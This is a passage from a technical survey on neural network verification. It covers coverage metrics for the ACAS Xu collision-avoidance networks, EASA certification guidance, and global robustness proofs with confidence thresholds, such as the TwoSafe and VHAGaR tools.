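Most states in the tables need no action. Damour and colleagues report that "clear of conflict" makes up 95% of the advisories at distances above 10,000 feet, but only 15% below 5,000 feet. So a network could score 95% at long range by never advising a turn. Their networks agreed with the table less often at short range.

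Boniol and colleagues measured this difference on five of the 45 standard networks:

| Network | Agreement where no action is needed | Agreement where a manoeuvre is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

If 95% of states need no action, the first network's overall agreement is 95.7%, even though it disagrees with the table in 43% of the states that need a manoeuvre. Half of all its disagreements would fall in those 5% of states. (Each network is meant for one range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Boniol and colleagues don't specify whether they tested each network only on states in its range. If they didn't, the figures may be too low.)

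The hybrid system corrects these disagreements with stored table entries, so their only effect is extra memory use. They would matter much more with a weaker fallback, such as abstaining when an incoming input fails certification. The system would then abstain most often in the encounters where the aircraft has to turn.

Builders should therefore report coverage separately for each level of risk. If a share $p_r$ of inputs has risk level $r$, and certified regions cover a share $C_r$ of those inputs, then

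$$\text{coverage} = \sum_r p_r\, C_r.$$

The most common level dominates the sum, however harmless it is. To measure the remaining risk, a builder can instead calculate $\sum_r p_r h_r (1-C_r)$, where the harm $h_r$ is the expected damage at level $r$ if the fallback is inadequate.

The 99.65% for HCAS is also an average over grid points. If 5% of the points need a manoeuvre and all the network's errors are among them, the network is wrong on 7% of the points that need one. The average gives every grid point equal weight, however often aircraft encounter that situation, so it is closer to volume coverage than to coverage.

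### What the aviation regulator asks for

In its guidance on machine learning in aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the machine-learning part. According to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), EASA doesn't prescribe a format or method for these definitions.

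According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance requires developers to show that the model is stable and robust throughout its domain, including under unusual combinations of conditions. Developers must also quantify how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data used to build it, though the guidance includes the caveat that statistical limits on this gap are usually too loose for large networks.

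Christensen and colleagues argue that their complete check meets this requirement with a limit of zero, because no grid point is new. This is true on the grid, but in flight it depends on whether rounding is acceptable. The argument is also their own reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA. A draft of the next edition, released in June 2026, splits the requirement into a limit calculated in advance and a check of the finished model. Christensen and colleagues expect the complete check to satisfy only the second part.

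EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods, including neural network verification. *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports in its summary that these methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives. They demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. The Collins benchmark in the verification competition is based on the same task. The project found that the tools need further development, especially for models with many inputs.

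Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, started with properties that should hold for every input, but verified them only around points in the test data. Their bearing proofs therefore don't cover the whole domain, and they leave calculating how much this could miss to future work.

### When a whole domain can be checked

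Checking a whole domain requires few inputs, a complete specification and a practical fallback. Cofer (2023), in the Collins Aerospace presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, sets similar limits for the most safety-critical uses. He says the network should have a simple domain or be small, with a few bounded numerical inputs, and he explicitly excludes images.

The size of the grid depends mostly on the number of inputs. With 41 values per input and 20 microseconds per state, a complete check takes about 39 minutes for five inputs, 46 days for seven and 8,600 years for ten. Many processors could share the work, but each additional input multiplies it by 41.

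The specification must give an acceptable answer for every state, which a list of separate properties usually doesn't do. Cofer describes tests on another collision-avoidance network, which always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A proof that the network handled the first case correctly would not have revealed the failure in the second.

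The fallback must work well enough on the inputs that need it and require few enough resources to include. It can be something other than a table. In a flight demonstration that Cofer presents, the system predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses between the network's plan and one from a conventional backup planner.

If the fallback is small and fast enough to handle every input, the network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into decision diagrams, which find the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and merge branches that lead to the same results. The diagrams give the table's exact advisory for every grid state and take only 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. On four small embedded computers, a lookup took 3 to 7 microseconds on average. The diagrams are an exact alternative to the networks for a single intruder, but they omit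 the tables' scores for each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders.

There are too many possible camera images for a complete check, and nobody has a table of the right answer for each one. Engineers can require daylight and good visibility for a landing system, but they can't say exactly which pixel values meet those conditions. A practical fallback may still exist, since a pilot can often abandon a landing and try again. But without a way to divide the possible images into pieces and prove something about each piece, the builder can't determine in advance which images need the fallback.

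## Can one proof cover every input on which the network is confident?

Engineers have no way to divide all possible camera images into pieces, but a confidence threshold divides any classifier's inputs into two groups. Suppose a verifier proves before deployment that the label is stable around every input on which the classifier's confidence exceeds the threshold. The system then only has to check whether its confidence on each new input exceeds the threshold, and every input that passes is certified.

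### Why the plain version is impossible

The most direct way to extend a local certificate to all inputs is to require that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label:

$$\|x - y\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

No useful classifier can satisfy this property, because it holds only for a network that gives every image the same label. Suppose a network labels one image as a 3 and another as a 7. If we blend the first into the second in steps that change no pixel by more than ε, the label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, which violates the property. The argument works for any positive ε, because a smaller ε only adds steps.

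### Leaving out the uncertain inputs

The violations occur at decision boundaries, where the network is unsure. The softmax function expresses this by turning the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The network's confidence is the largest of them:

$$\text{conf}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

At a boundary the top two scores are equal, so confidence there can't exceed 50%. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore require stability only around inputs with a confidence above a threshold κ:

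$$\|x - y\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \text{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The idea comes from *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), which trains classifiers for security tasks to satisfy several global properties at once.

The system has to run the network anyway, so the runtime check adds only one comparison. If the confidence is above κ, the system accepts the label; otherwise, it uses its fallback. If noise or an attacker has moved the input by at most ε, the clean original has the same label as the accepted input. Certifying each input on arrival leads to the same conclusion but takes far more computing time. Once the proof exists, coverage is the share of familiar inputs with a confidence above κ.

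### The two clusters again

In the two-cluster drawing, take the network whose scores are max(0, 10 − s) for class A and max(0, s − 10) for class B, where s is the sum of the two coordinates. The leading score is ahead by |s − 10|, so the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|s-10|}}.$$

This exceeds 90% when the lead is above ln 9, or about 2.2. The network is therefore confident in two zones: class A when s is below 7.8, and class B when s is above 12.2. The system uses its fallback in the band between them. Changing both coordinates by up to ε changes s by at most 2ε, so if ε is at most 1.1, no such change can alter the label of an input in either zone.

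The new point (3.0, 3.1), which all five certified boxes missed, has a confidence of 98% and is now covered. The next table gives the coverage for three thresholds, assuming that each class is spread evenly over a square with side 2 around its centre.

| Threshold | Confident zones | Largest ε that holds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | s below 8.9 or above 11.1 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 90% | s below 7.8 or above 12.2 | 1.10 | 99.5% |
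| 99% | s below 5.4 or above 14.6 | 2.30 | 25% |

A higher threshold gives a larger radius but leaves more ordinary inputs in the band. A threshold of only 60% would be enough for the old radius of 0.2. The system still needs a novelty check for points like (−20, −20).

### Comparing two runs

A local proof fixes one input and lets the other vary in a small region. In a global proof, both inputs vary over the whole domain, and the verifier has to compare the network's outputs on them. Computer scientists call this a 2-safety property because a violation consists of two runs, neither of which is a violation by itself.

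In 2024, Athavale and colleagues combined two copies of the network into one that takes two inputs, one for each copy. They then used Marabou, an ordinary verifier, to search for two nearby inputs that get different labels, where the network is confident about the first. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU units, which squares the number of on-off combinations. A network with 15 units goes from about 33,000 combinations to about a billion. Local proofs are also easier because many units stay on or stay off throughout a small region, and fewer do across a whole domain.

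Softmax is a further difficulty, because Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues replaced softmax with an approximation, which is almost exact for two labels. For $n$ labels, its error can reach

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2},$$

plus a small term. This is 17 percentage points for three labels, 33 for five and 50 for ten. To certify a threshold of 90% with five labels, the verifier has to prove the property for all approximate confidences above about 57%. The method is therefore impractical for the ten digits of MNIST, and Athavale and colleagues limit it to between two and five labels.

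*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids softmax by measuring confidence as the top score's lead over the runner-up. Its tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest lead that guarantees a stable label. If VHAGaR runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds on that lead, and the upper bound is a safe threshold.

The tests of VHAGaR used image networks with between 20 and 2,077 neurons and a three-hour limit. The two bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 when the search used Marabou. One test placed a black square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of the image. VHAGaR found the exact lead above which adding this square to any image the network classifies as a 2 can't change the classification to a 3.

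### Tracking the difference

A verifier can greatly overestimate the difference between two separate runs of a network. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues therefore track this difference as well as the runs themselves in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

Their small example network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, between 0 and 1. Its two units compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, a − b), and its output is their sum. Passing bounds through the layers puts the output between 0 and 3, so two runs could apparently differ by 3. If the inputs of the two runs are within 0.1 of each other, however, a + b and a − b can each differ by at most 0.2. A ReLU unit never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. (The true maximum is 0.2.)

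Their tool, TwoSafe, describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several directions, and a dial for each direction can take any value from −1 to 1. For an input between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, TwoSafe starts with

$$x = 0.5 + 0.45\,d_1 + 0.05\,d_2, \qquad y = 0.5 + 0.45\,d_1 + 0.05\,d_3.$$

The shared dial $d_1$ moves both inputs together across the range, and the other two dials move them apart by at most 0.1. If every dial were shared, the two inputs would always be identical, and the proof would not cover any real perturbation. Using only separate dials would allow the inputs to be up to 1 apart, which would make the bounds too loose.

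TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network, one for each run and one for the difference between them. For every pair of different labels, it then solves a linear program to check whether the first run could confidently give one label while the second gives the other. Like the 2024 method, TwoSafe approximates softmax, but less coarsely. It treats a label as confident if its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Every input with a confidence above κ meets this condition, so the proof covers them all. With more than two labels, some less confident inputs also meet it, which can make the proof harder than necessary.

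If all the linear programs rule out a violation, the proof is complete. If one doesn't, TwoSafe checks the suspected counterexample by running the network on it. If the counterexample is false, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by halving the range of a dial, which makes the two pieces overlap slightly. Halving the input range instead would miss pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of the cut.

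### The two-sided version

Athavale and colleagues also introduce a weaker property, which requires two nearby inputs to have the same label only if the network is confident about both. They argue that the network can be allowed to label a slightly altered dog photograph "cat" with 60% confidence if the system rejects every answer below 80%.

In the two-cluster drawing, this allows about twice the radius. At a threshold of 90%, the two confident zones are 4.4 apart in s, so the two-sided property holds for any ε below about 2.2.

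The two-sided property supports a weaker conclusion at run time. The network labels (4.2, 4.2) as A with 83% confidence. Adding 2 to each coordinate gives (6.2, 6.2), which it labels as B with 92% confidence. The system would accept the changed label even though the property holds for changes of 2, because the property protects only clean inputs on which the network was confident. The system can't tell whether a received input started out as one of those.

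### The networks and thresholds

The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network within a two-hour time limit. LHC identifies particles in a physics experiment, and HAR uses wearable sensors to recognise activities such as walking.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% (1.5 s) | 60% (2.0 s) |
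| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% (0.7 s) | 80% (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% (1.9 hours) | 60% (1.9 hours) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% (1.4 s) | 60% (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% (2.5 s) | 90% (11 s) |

The 2024 method succeeded only on the Law School network, where it took about two seconds. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. The largest network it had previously verified had 15 ReLU units, so 500 is a considerable advance. Blohm and colleagues had put the limit for such proofs at a few hundred parameters, but a single first-layer unit in the HAR network can have 561 weights. The comparison doesn't include VHAGaR, which had already produced bounds for networks with about 2,000 neurons.

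The radii are small. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.01 is half a percent of each sensor's range. At that radius, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the two-sided property at a threshold of 60%. The counterexample also disproves the one-sided property at the same radius and threshold, which TwoSafe had run out of memory checking.

The ACAS Xu proof covers only part of the network's domain. In scaled units, the two angles could each vary over a range of 1, but the distance could vary over only 0.08 and each speed over only 0.05. Even so, the two-sided proof at 60% needed 168,798 splits. The HAR proofs needed none, perhaps partly because the HAR network's training method kept the weights small.

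Local proofs still reach much larger networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) verified local properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, bounding how much each score can differ between two nearby inputs. If no score changes by more than δ, any input whose top score leads by more than 2δ keeps its label, so these bounds could also provide a threshold. The method proved 50 of 156 properties on the largest network tested, which had 9,518 neurons. For image networks, however, both inputs had to lie within 12/256 of one chosen image, so these proofs cover only small regions.

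### How much ordinary data is above the threshold?

Athavale and colleagues did not report in 2024 or 2026 what share of real data exceeds their confidence thresholds, so the coverage of these proofs is unknown. Measuring it would only require running each network on fresh inputs and counting those whose confidence exceeds the threshold.

The proof could cover few inputs, because the property is easiest to prove at high confidence thresholds, where it has to hold for fewer inputs. For ACAS Xu, the one-sided proof took three minutes at a 99% threshold and almost two hours at 70%, and it timed out at 60%. If no input reaches the threshold, the property is trivially true and the proof covers no inputs.

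TwoSafe includes a simple test of whether any confident inputs exist, which looks for one at the centre of each zonotope. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proof may cover no inputs. Finding one confident input also doesn't show that confidence is common in real data.

The 2024 result for German Credit, a network that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, may have the same problem. Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 70% but report that above 75% the network is robust at all input distances. If the largest distance they tested, ε = 1.0, spans the full range of every input, then one prediction with confidence above 75% would mean that every applicant gets the same label. The counterexamples show that the network gives both labels, so in that case no prediction can exceed 75% confidence. Such low confidence would not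 be surprising, because the network is right only 71% of the time.

Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate network with low confidence is miscalibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and that other methods can correct this. But the correction may not make the proof cover more inputs. A common correction divides all the scores by a constant, which leaves every label unchanged. With two labels, halving the scores lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. A proof that held for inputs above 90% now holds for inputs above 75%, but these are the same inputs.

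### Confident mistakes

Networks are often confident when they are wrong, and Tjeng and colleagues note that this applies to adversarial examples. If an adversarial example lies within ε of a correctly classified input, the one-sided property is false at any threshold below the network's confidence on that example. Overconfidence can therefore make a proof impossible at a useful threshold, though it can't invalidate a proof.

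The confidence threshold may have to be very high. In a related fairness test, Athavale and colleagues checked whether changing a defendant's recorded ethnicity could change a network's prediction of reoffending. They found a counterexample with 96.9% confidence. A proof succeeded only with the threshold at 99.9%, and it took almost three hours.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen consider every possible image, including noise, so counterexamples needn't resemble real data. The resulting confidence threshold is safe for real images but may be higher than necessary for them. Training can help, and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant already guarantee stability for every input whose top class score is far enough above the next highest.

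The proof also covers only stability, so the system still accepts the network's confident mistakes.

A partial reply is that the one-sided property makes ordinary test accuracy useful against attacks. Suppose an attacker receives a random clean input and may change it by at most ε, which doesn't affect its true label. If the system accepts the changed input, the network gave the clean input the same label. The accepted label can be wrong only if the network was already wrong on the clean input, so

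$$P(\text{accepted and wrong under attack}) \le P(\text{wrong on the clean input}).$$

For a network with 98.8% accuracy, an attacker could cause an accepted error on at most 1.2% of inputs. The attacker could still send many correctly classified inputs to the fallback, so errors might make up more than 1.2% of the accepted inputs.

With the two-sided property, the attacker may also succeed on any clean input below the threshold. If 20% of clean inputs are below it, the limit can rise to 21.2%. A sampling method like that of Blohm and colleagues can handle larger networks but leaves some probability that a confident input is unstable.
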